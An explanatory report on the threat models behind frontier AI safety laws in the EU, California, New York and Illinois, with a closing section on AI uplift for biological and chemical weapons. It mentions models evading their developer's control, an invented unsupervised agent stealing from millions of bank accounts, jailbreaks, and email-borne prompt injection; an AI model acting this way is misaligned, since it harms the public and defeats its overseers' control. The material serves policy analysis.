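# The threat models behind frontier AI safety rules, and how well the obligations match them

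## What a threat model is, and which rules rest on one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that put duties on the companies that train such models, and the European Union has published a code of practice that spells out similar duties under its AI Act. These rules aim to prevent a few very large harms. A model might help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, might do damage that nobody told it to do. People might lose the ability to correct a model or switch it off. Each duty rests on some idea of how such a harm would come about. If that idea is wrong, or the duty addresses the wrong part of it, a company can comply in full without reducing the danger.

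A threat model is that idea written out as an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, with which capabilities and against which defences. The glossary of Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the part of the EU code that deals with the largest risks (the Code, for short), calls the work of making one "systemic risk modelling". "Systemic risk" is the EU's phrase for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and modelling it means specifying the pathways by which it might arise. Many people call this threat modelling, but the Code avoids that phrase because it already has a meaning in cybersecurity, where engineers use it for working out how an attacker could get into a particular computer system.

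### From source to harm

The pathway in a threat model has six steps: source, capability, access, action, failure of defences, and harm. In a burglary, for example, a burglar wants the family silver (source). He can pick a lock (capability), reaches the back door unseen (access), and goes in and fills a bag (action). The alarm is off and the neighbours are away (failure of defences), so the family loses its silver (harm). Blocking any one step prevents the loss. A better lock works on capability, and a high wall works on access. A police record of the burglary blocks none of the steps that night, though it may help protect the house next door later.

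With a frontier model, the source of the threat can be a person, such as a terrorist or an extortionist, or the model itself. Capability is what the model can do combined with what its user can already do. Access is a way of using the model, such as a paid account, a stolen copy or a free download. Defences are whatever should still stop the attempt, such as the developer's filters or a hospital's up-to-date software.

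A threat model is easier to test when its steps are specific. Companies that sign the Code must name the attackers they intend to protect their models from, and the glossary describes one kind in detail: a team comparable to ten experienced professionals, working for several months with up to EUR 1 million and attack infrastructure already in place, but with no foothold inside the company. A developer can hire a similar team to see whether it gets in, which would not be possible if the attackers were described only as "malicious actors". Other parts of the Code are less exact. After drawing up scenarios and modelling the risk, signatories estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and they may express these estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers.

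### The vocabulary of risk

The Code lists a model's capabilities (what it is able to do) and propensities (what it tends to do) as separate sources of risk. Skill at cyberattack is a capability, while "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard to legal duties) is a propensity. When a criminal uses a model to cause harm, the criminal supplies the bad intention, so capability matters most. When a model causes harm that nobody ordered, much of the risk depends on its propensities. These are harder to test, because solving a hard hacking exercise proves that a model has the skill, but behaving well in a test does not prove that it will behave well elsewhere.

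Uplift is the added ability that a model gives a person to do something harmful. It depends on the person and the task as well as the model, since the same answer may help a chemistry student a great deal and add nothing to what a professional knows. Marginal risk, a related idea on a larger scale, is the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools and public information. A model could give a few people large uplift and still add little risk if those people don't want to hurt anyone or if later defences hold.

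The closest thing to marginal risk in the American laws is an exclusion in California's SB 53. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot, so ten equally dangerous models would all count. The European Code, by contrast, exempts a model from its security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Each public release of a more capable model's weights can therefore loosen the security duty for weaker models.

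Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including before any release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the report that a developer must publish with each new model is not due while the model is used only internally. However, the largest developers must describe how they manage the risks of internal use and send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download in the form of its parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine its outputs. Once people have copies, the developer can no longer filter their requests or close their accounts, and a recall (one of the remedies in the Code) would reach only those who chose to cooperate.

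### When an obligation matches a threat

An obligation is something a law or code requires a developer to do, disclose or refrain from. It matches a threat model if it binds the right party, applies before the harm occurs, blocks a step in the pathway to that harm, and allows someone to check compliance.

Suppose the threat is a criminal group stealing a model, and the obligation is the Code's duty to keep model weights secure. The two match well. The duty falls on the right party, the developer, who holds the files, and it lasts from development until the developer deletes or publishes the weights. It blocks the threat at the point where the group would gain access to the model. Outsiders can check compliance, because signatories commit to having testers attack their systems and, where their own expertise falls short, to independent security reviews. The same duty does nothing about a terrorist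 who uses the model through an ordinary paid subscription, because he doesn't need the files.

California requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger). The timing limits how much a report can prevent, because in three of the statute's four kinds of incident somebody has already suffered harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reports made after a disaster can still help prevent another if someone reads them and acts on them.

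### The argument of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 authors, set out an early full case for such rules, based on three problems.

Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, have improved quite suddenly. Users also find new abilities after release through better prompting, added tools or fine-tuning (further training on special data). Researchers dispute the sudden jumps, as the white paper acknowledges, but the argument hardly depends on them, because nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything it might do.

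Deployed models are also hard to make safe. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want from a model, and users get around its refusals with prompts called "jailbreaks". An email can contain hidden instructions that make an AI assistant send out its owner's private data. Harm also often depends on context that the developer never sees, since the same copywriting skill can be used to write a company memo or a propaganda campaign.

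Another problem is proliferation. Frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Developers may release the weights, or thieves may steal them before release. At the time of writing, rivals commonly reproduced or improved on a new result within one to two years. If that pace still holds, a rule that keeps a dangerous capability from the public delays its spread by a year or two, and outside defences have to improve in that time.

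In terms of the pathway, these problems are unknown capability, weak control over action and poorly contained access. They also help explain why the duties fall on developers rather than on the people who would do the harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that criminals, terrorists and hostile states are much harder to regulate than companies.

In 2023 this argument was about the next generation of models. The authors did not think the systems then in use had capabilities that severe. Some of the authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, which would come under any such regime and might prefer some versions of it to others. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called suspicion about this "healthy" in their short summary, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*.

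The white paper's proposals for letting governments see what developers are doing have been adopted most widely. All three state laws now include disclosure duties and incident reports, and California also protects whistleblowers. Detailed standards exist mainly in Europe, in the Code. SB 53 requires a large developer only to describe its tests, its safeguards and its approach to national, international and industry standards, and then to comply with its own document. The Code includes commitments to testing before release and outside scrutiny. The white paper also suggested licences for deploying frontier models, and perhaps for developing them, but none of the rules enacted so far includes one. It also suggested that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one model generation to the next, but neither the Code nor SB 53 includes this.

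### The rules and their status

The AI Act is binding law, and the Code is a voluntary way to comply with it. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the obligations it covers. The United States has no equivalent federal statute. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, and a voluntary accord between the White House and the industry.

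That left regulation to the states. New York's legislature passed a Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that was in some ways stricter than SB 53. It would have prohibited the deployment of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amendments align the law with California's and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and its heaviest duties fall on an upper tier of large developers (Davis Polk, 2026).

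Illinois came third with *Public Act 104-0538*, which defines catastrophic risk much as California does, so the two states work from nearly the same threat models. Illinois goes further than California by requiring developers to pay for an independent outside audit, a difference that Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls significant.

| Rule | Date | Status in October 2026 | Whom it binds | Main obligations | Source |
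|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and the Code | Act 2024, Code July 2025 | Act in force; Code voluntary | Providers (the EU's word for developers) of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce risks, secure weights, report incidents, hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable | Future of Life Institute |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Published framework, report with each new model, incident reports, whistleblower protection | AGORA, Tam |
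| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Published framework, disclosures to the state, incident reports | Davis Polk, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Large AI developers | Transparency and incident reports as in California, plus a yearly independent audit | Skadden |
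| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Vetoed | Nobody | Would have required shutdown capability, safety measures before training and yearly audits | Future of Privacy Forum |

The obligations in these texts, and in the proposals around them, come in eight kinds:

- Safeguards: measures that make a model or its service harder to misuse, such as training it to refuse or filtering what goes in and out.
- Evaluation: tests of what a model can do and tends to do, by the developer or by outsiders.
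- Weight security: protection of the model's parameters against theft, leaks and copying by the model itself.
- Published framework: a public document in which the developer sets out how it assesses and manages the largest risks.
- Incident report: notice to an authority, within a deadline, that something has gone seriously wrong.
- Audit: an independent check on whether the developer has done what the law and its own framework require.
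- Whistleblower protection: a ban on silencing or punishing employees who report dangers or violations.
- Stop order: a duty to hold back, withdraw or shut down a model, or an authority's power to make the developer do so.

SB 1047 belongs in the table because lawmakers keep reviving parts of it. After vetoing the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group, and SB 53 grew out of its report. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047. SB 53 left out the shutdown capability, the duties before training, the outside audits and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has since revived the audit requirement, and the engrossed version of its bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also included the 72-hour deadline. Proposals in Congress now include mechanisms to suspend or shut down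 dangerous systems.

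## How the laws define the harm they are meant to prevent

Most duties in the American laws depend on a definition of harm. A large developer in California must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", so it can leave out any danger the term doesn't cover. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act used a different term, "critical harm", for a more demanding purpose. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that could enable critical harm, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The laws that followed use "catastrophic risk" for a milder purpose, to define what a developer must write about and report.

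### Catastrophic risk in California

In the copy of SB 53 that AGORA hosts, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a very large harm. Handling includes development, storage, use and deployment. The harm is large enough if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or if damage to property (or loss of it) comes to more than $1 billion. It must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

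1. giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where the act is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
3. "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The definition covers only the risks on its list, so it would not apply if a model helped a bomber make an ordinary explosive, however many people died.

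Summaries often shorten the first threshold to "50 deaths", as the committee's own synopsis does, but a poisoning that kills nobody and seriously injures 51 people is also large enough to meet it. For the billion-dollar threshold, property can be tangible or intangible, which should bring in destroyed data and emptied bank accounts. A fall in share value doesn't count. If a cyberattack did $300 million of damage to a company's systems and cut its market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count towards the billion.

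SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk can apply before anyone is hurt. Someone has to judge how likely the harm is, and the law doesn't say how probable a risk must be to count as "material". The developer makes that judgement first. Its framework must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the statute doesn't set them.

The committee's case for these three pathways starts from marginal risk, which the working group convened by Governor Newsom had recommended as the basis for policy. The committee says each pathway involves something that used to require expert knowledge. A search engine might lead someone to information about dangerous pathogens, whereas a frontier model can put that information together and guide the user through making one. This argument fits the weapons pathway well but the other two less well, because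 a search engine could not evade its owner's control even when an expert used it. For those two, the committee argues instead that frontier models can operate with little or no human prompting.

The definition therefore combines two kinds of threat, a model that helps a person (the weapons pathway) and a model that acts by itself (the other two pathways). Cyberattacks are in the second group, although a model can also help a person carry them out.

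The statute does not define "expert-level." Expert-level help most naturally means help of the kind an expert could give. Under that reading, coaching in basic laboratory technique might not qualify, even if it were exactly what a beginner lacked. The phrase could also mean help that raises the user to an expert's level, which would include such coaching and be closer to the meaning of uplift.

The model must also be a frontier model, which means it must be general-purpose. This excludes one of the committee's examples of chemical danger, an AI drug-design system that researchers altered in 2022 to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Such a specialised system would not meet SB 53's definition of a foundation model, so its developer would have no obligations under the act for it.

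The whistleblower section of SB 53 repeats the definition but widens it to cover any foundation model, with no minimum computing power. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the published framework need not cover that model.

### What California excludes

The exclusion for public information covers only information that a model outputs. A developer can rely on it if similar information is available in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. The exclusion does not cover an agent breaking into a bank, even with a well-known technique, because the danger comes from the agent's actions.

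Another exclusion covers "lawful activity of the federal government". If a military unit used a frontier model in a lawful cyber operation, the developer would not have to treat the resulting danger as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity or the activity of state and foreign governments.

The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes "in combination with other software", if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It changes very little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. It may reassure a company whose model is one of many components in someone else's product.

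Several of these limits came late, in amended text dated 5 September 2025, six days before the hearing. The committee lists the exemptions for public information, share values and federal activity among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. The same amendments merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

### The same words in New York and Illinois

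New York adopted the same definition after negotiations. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a text that took much of its wording from California's law and kept several of New York's own provisions.

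New York took the definition from SB 53, among other provisions. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that made the amendments, replaced the earlier article with a new one. Its thresholds, pathways and exclusions all match SB 53, and a separate section excludes lost share value. It also adds a provision on causation, under which the act doesn't stop a large developer from arguing that another person or factor may be responsible for the harm. A developer would very likely make that argument after a disaster in which a criminal used its model.

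The engrossed version of Illinois's bill repeats California's pathways and exclusions, and the enacted law, Public Act 104-0538, keeps the same numbers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The law firm's summary lists "fraud" among the crimes, but the engrossed bill doesn't use that word. The firm probably meant "theft by false pretense", which is obtaining property by lying.

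A company can therefore use one analysis of catastrophic risk in all three states, but any mistake in California's wording is now in the other two laws as well.

### Systemic risk in Europe

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk, and the Code breaks that definition into three essential characteristics. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain (the businesses and users that build on a model or depend on it).

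The Code lists five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It also lists six characteristics that strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, including speed, difficulty of reversal, and the possibility that a few people could cause harm far out of proportion to their number. The definition of systemic risk does not specify a number of casualties or a sum of money.

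Four risks are on every signatory's list whatever its own analysis concludes. In choosing them the drafters took account of "international approaches", to which recital 110 of the Act refers:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: enabling attacks or accidents, at any stage from the design of a weapon to its use.
- Loss of control: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
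- Cyber offence: enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including by making them easier for new attackers.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers. No American definition includes this, for reasons that belong to the later discussion of manipulation.

Much of the difference between the European and Californian definitions comes from their verbs. Three of the four European risks are risks from *enabling* something, so the definition can cover harm that a person does with the model's help. SB 53 refers to a frontier model *doing* something, and that something is assistance to a person only in the weapons pathway.

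The laws also treat accidents differently. If a legitimate laboratory followed a model's bad advice and released a pathogen by mistake, the event would fit the European description. Under SB 53, someone would have to show that the model had helped to create or release a weapon, which is much harder when nobody intended to do so.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. The Code gives them a long list of examples, including major accidents, concentration of power, and risks to economic security, privacy, the environment, and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. A signatory compiles a list of candidates, considers the nature and sources of each, and decides which ones are systemic for its model.

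EU law uses "systemic risk" both for the effects of widespread reliance on AI, such as disruption of the labour market, and for cyberattacks and biological attacks. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, as the California committee summarises it, uses the phrase for the effects of widespread reliance and puts the attacks under "malicious use".

### Three test cases

The following cases are invented. All three involve a model large enough for every one of the laws.

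In the hospital attack, a criminal wants ransom money from a group of hospitals. He asks a model to find weaknesses in their software, reads the answer, tells it which weakness to use, checks the attack code and launches it himself. He goes back to the model whenever something fails. Sixty patients die while the hospitals' systems are down.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent with access to payment tools and no human monitoring it takes $40 from each of 30 million bank accounts, or $1.2 billion in all.

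A user asks a model for help with a chemical weapon. About half of what the model tells him is in textbooks. The rest is a diagnosis of why his own attempts have failed, which he couldn't have found anywhere else. The weapon seriously injures 70 people.

| Definition | Hospital attack | Many small thefts | Chemical weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: size of harm | Large enough (60 deaths) | Large enough if all the thefts are one incident | Large enough (70 serious injuries) |
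| California SB 53: pathway | Probably none, because a human directs the model | Unsupervised theft | Expert-level help with a weapon |
| California SB 53: exclusions | None applies | None applies | Covers the textbook half only |
| California SB 53: result | Probably outside | Inside, if one incident | Inside |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | As in California |
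| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| EU Code: four specified risks | Inside, as cyber offence | Depends on the agent's methods | Inside, as a chemical risk |
| EU Code: other systemic risks | Not needed | Possible, for instance as a risk to economic security | Not needed |

The hospital attack is the most troubling result because it is the kind of AI-assisted disaster people commonly imagine. SB 53's second pathway covers a cyberattack only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, so it excludes this attack, in which the criminal provides all three.

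There is still an argument for including a criminal who uses the model. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature refers to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses" as well as malfunctions, and mentions AI-enabled hacking. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. A court might then decide that oversight is "meaningful" only if the person providing it is trying to prevent harm, so a criminal's oversight would not count.

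The better reading seems to be that a human-directed cyberattack falls outside the definition. "Intervention" and "supervision" are everyday words for what the criminal is doing. The Legislature also wrote "assistance" into the pathway just before this one, so it knew how to cover a model that helps a person.

The third pathway would not cover this case, even if the criminal used a jailbreak to get past the model's refusals. The pathway requires the model to evade the control of its developer or user. In a jailbreak, the user evades the developer's rules and the model obeys the user. The developer does lose some control over how people use its model, but if that were enough, every successful jailbreak would count as a model escaping control.

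The gap narrows when the criminal delegates more. If he tells an agent to attack the hospitals and nobody supervises what follows, the attack falls inside the second pathway. It doesn't matter that he gave the order, because the definition depends on whether someone supervised the conduct. Many cases between these extremes are unclear. A criminal who reads a progress report every hour and types "continue" is intervening in some sense, but SB 53 has no test for when intervention becomes meaningful. The same 60 deaths could therefore fall inside or outside the definition depending on how closely he supervised the agent.

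This matters less for testing than for safeguards. A developer that tests whether its model can attack a network unaided will learn a good deal about what the model could do with a skilled person directing it. But its published framework could omit measures against human-directed hacking, such as spotting and closing a criminal's account, without leaving a gap in its treatment of catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

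The many small thefts are nearly the reverse. SB 53 names this threat quite precisely as unsupervised theft, and it would still be theft if the agent obtained the money by lying to the account holders. The difficulty is the size of the loss. The statute doesn't specify whether 30 million small thefts are one incident or 30 million. One agent on one continuous run looks like a single incident. If many customers each ran their own copy of the same model, and every copy stole a little, the losses would be much harder to add together. And if the single agent had reached only 20 million accounts, the total would have been $800 million, too little to meet the definition.

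None of Europe's four specified risks clearly fits the thefts. They may not involve loss of control, since someone might still be able to stop an agent that nobody is watching. They could count as cyber offence if the agent hacked into the accounts, or as harmful manipulation if it deceived their owners on a large scale. If the agent misused payment access that someone had given it, the provider would have to identify the risk itself under the open-ended part of the list.

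Every definition covers the chemical weapon, though a developer could argue that the exclusion for public information applies. The exclusion covers the textbook half of the information, which is available elsewhere in "a substantially similar form", but not the diagnosis of the user's failed attempts, which no public source contains.

In a harder case, the model uses only public facts, scattered over 200 papers, but arranges them into a working plan that isn't public. The committee's comparison with search engines suggests that frontier models are more dangerous because they put information together and guide the user, so the plan should count. The words "substantially similar form" support this reading but don't settle it. The Code has no such exclusion for public information in its chemical and biological risks. Public availability still affects the assessment, since a model that only repeats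 a textbook does little to lower the barrier for an attacker.

### Is the bar too high?

One complaint about the thresholds is that they ignore harms people already suffer. Legal Examiner, a legal news site, gives examples such as an algorithm that denied insurance claims without doctors reviewing each one, and software that allegedly chose employees for layoffs because they had taken medical or family leave. The incident-reporting duty in Illinois does not cover any of these cases.

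The reply is that other laws cover this harm. The layoff lawsuit alleges breaches of existing discrimination and labour law, and the duties in all three state texts are in addition to those in other laws. The frontier laws were meant for dangers that society had not already learned to handle, which is what the working group meant by marginal risk. This is a sound defence of having a narrow statute.

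Marginal risk may explain why the law should cover AI-assisted chemical attacks, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should include an attack that seriously injures 51 people and exclude one that seriously injures 45.

A better defence of the threshold is that developers have to judge the risk in advance, when nobody knows how large the harm will be. A model that can help someone make a chemical weapon capable of injuring 45 people can probably help with one that would injure 60. A developer who assesses the risk honestly is unlikely to find the first danger and rule out the second, so the threshold probably exempts very few weapons risks.

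The defence is weaker for theft and extortion. These harms often come from many separate incidents, each causing well under $1 billion in damage, so a developer could reasonably foresee a great deal of total damage and still conclude that no single incident would reach the threshold. The defence is also weaker after an incident, when the number of victims is known and a duty to report may depend on it.

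Lower thresholds would also have a drawback. At ten injuries or $10 million, the definition would start to cover ordinary crimes in which someone happened to use a chatbot, and developers would have to spread their attention over far more cases. Setting a lower dollar threshold only for theft and extortion would avoid most of this problem. So would counting related incidents together, as most non-lawyers would count the 30 million thefts.

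### A closed list or an open one

California's design makes the law easier to enforce. A large developer that makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Such penalties would be harder to justify if "catastrophic risk" had no settled limits. The hospital attack is a borderline case, but both sides in a dispute would at least be arguing over the same few lines of the law.

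The definition covers only the dangers it lists, and it excludes slow harms because it requires a single incident. If a model gradually weakened public trust in elections over several years, the harm would have no specific date, no count of injured people and no listed pathway.

Europe's open category can cover both kinds of danger, but only if the provider decides that they are systemic. Two providers with similar models could list different risks, and outsiders might never find out. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only in limited circumstances. It adds that providers decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must set the criteria in advance and can't adjust them as a release date approaches.

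The Code's four specified risks are a partial remedy. A signatory can't drop them from its list, and for each one it must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

The lists will need revision as the threats change. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs who led its drafting recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. New York's enforcement office must report every year from 2028 and include any changes to the law that it recommends, which could include adding a new pathway. California also requires its Department of Technology to conduct an annual review, but this covers only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, not that of catastrophic risk.

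## Help with biological and chemical weapons

In the threat model for chemical and biological weapons, a person intends the harm and does the physical work, while the AI model provides information and advice. What the model adds therefore depends on what that person lacks. Under the Code (the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*), a model can raise the risk by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, which matters most for beginners, or by significantly increasing the impact they achieve, which matters most for people who could have built some kind of weapon without it.

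### From intent to release

The pathway to an attack begins with someone who wants to poison or infect a large number of people. For now that someone is human, as there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (2026). A model probably does little to create the intention, and a developer can do little about it beyond noticing a worrying customer.

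The person usually lacks knowledge. He may not know which approaches are realistic, or why his last attempt failed. Much of this information may be in print, but specialists wrote it for other specialists. A model can help with this step more than any other, because it explains things at the reader's level and keeps answering follow-up questions.

To get that help, he needs access to a model that will give it. If he uses a developer's own service, the developer can refuse his requests, watch them for patterns and close his account. If he runs a downloaded model on his own computer, nobody can do any of this.

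Laboratory skills are harder to get from a chatbot. Some laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to recognise by eye whether cells are healthy, which people acquire by doing a procedure many times. A model can suggest what went wrong, but somebody still has to do the work. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* (October 2026) quotes the security researcher Brendan Walker-Munro as saying that having the method is still different from being able to carry it out. The report says the equipment and materials cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that experts expect laboratory automation to lower the practical barrier.

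The person must also acquire materials. A model may help him plan, but a supplier still has to accept and ship the order. A model could also give advice on the last step, release, but it doesn't affect how quickly doctors notice an outbreak or whether a vaccine exists.

A chemical attack involves the same steps, but a chemical does not spread from one victim to the next, so the harm depends more on how much the attacker can make and deliver. Controlling the ingredients therefore matters more. Nearly all the experimental evidence on AI uplift concerns biology, and it would be unwise to apply the numbers to chemistry.

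### Novices, trained people and states

A novice lacks almost everything on this list, so other people have many chances to stop him. A filter that blocks dangerous questions may be enough, because he doesn't know how to rephrase them and can't tell whether an answer from a worse source is right.

A trained biologist already has the practical skill, and often a laboratory and an account with suppliers. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that AI amplifies the expertise such people have but does not remove the need for it (quoted from The Guardian in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*). Experts in the Guardian article regard organisations with existing resources as the more immediate risk.

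In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed five real cases in which researchers had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. One involved planning experiments to help a bird flu virus spread more easily among mammals. All the users were scientists outside the United States, and Anthropic banned their accounts, Lianhe Zaobao reported. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the topic alone doesn't reveal the purpose. One warning sign was that some users looked for ways around the restrictions after Claude blocked their first requests. Rules aimed at people like these should require developers to monitor behaviour over many conversations and to check who the customer is and who oversees the work.

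A state has its own laboratories and scientists, and perhaps its own AI models, so a refusal from a commercial chatbot is only a minor inconvenience. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which argues that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that stopping a state programme depends mostly on deterrence by other governments. The developer can help mainly by preventing the state from stealing a model better than its own.

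### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the novice case directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to have the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The participants used a harmless virus and worked individually, without instructions, on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

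The trial's main outcome was whether participants finished all three core tasks. Four people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the result is weak evidence for or against uplift. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

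The researchers also fitted a statistical model after the fact that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a drop of about a quarter in their chance of success and a rise to more than two and a half times. Other results suggest some benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

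The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, so its absolute success rates overstate how often attackers would succeed. Other conditions pushed the rates down, since participants had only four hours of training in using AI models and could not study at home. The developers' safety classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous content) were off, so the estimate applies to models without one of their main safeguards. Hong and colleagues say the result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. One of their two funders, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

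Tests on a computer show a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The study was smaller, with 57 participants. Accuracy on written and programming problems is also not the same as success in a laboratory. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices did not get all the help the models could give.

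*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that little of this ability reached the laboratory because many participants used the wrong materials or lacked a workable method. This is less comforting than a lack of hands-on skill would be, because a better chatbot might fix it. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them together. The original coding counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right pieces, but only 12 finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people went into their last attempt with both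 the right pieces and a workable method, so the success rate for the lab work itself could have been as high as 41%.

The 41% probably overstates the rest of the group's ability, because people who choose correctly may also be better at the practical work. But the reanalysis weakens the idea that practical skill was the only barrier. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. In an essay, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. People from SecureBio were involved in the essay, the reanalysis and the computer-based study, so the three are not independent of each other. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models would settle the question, but nobody seems to have published one.

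### What developers report about 2026 models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for this risk. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a known weapon with potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns help for experts with new weapons.

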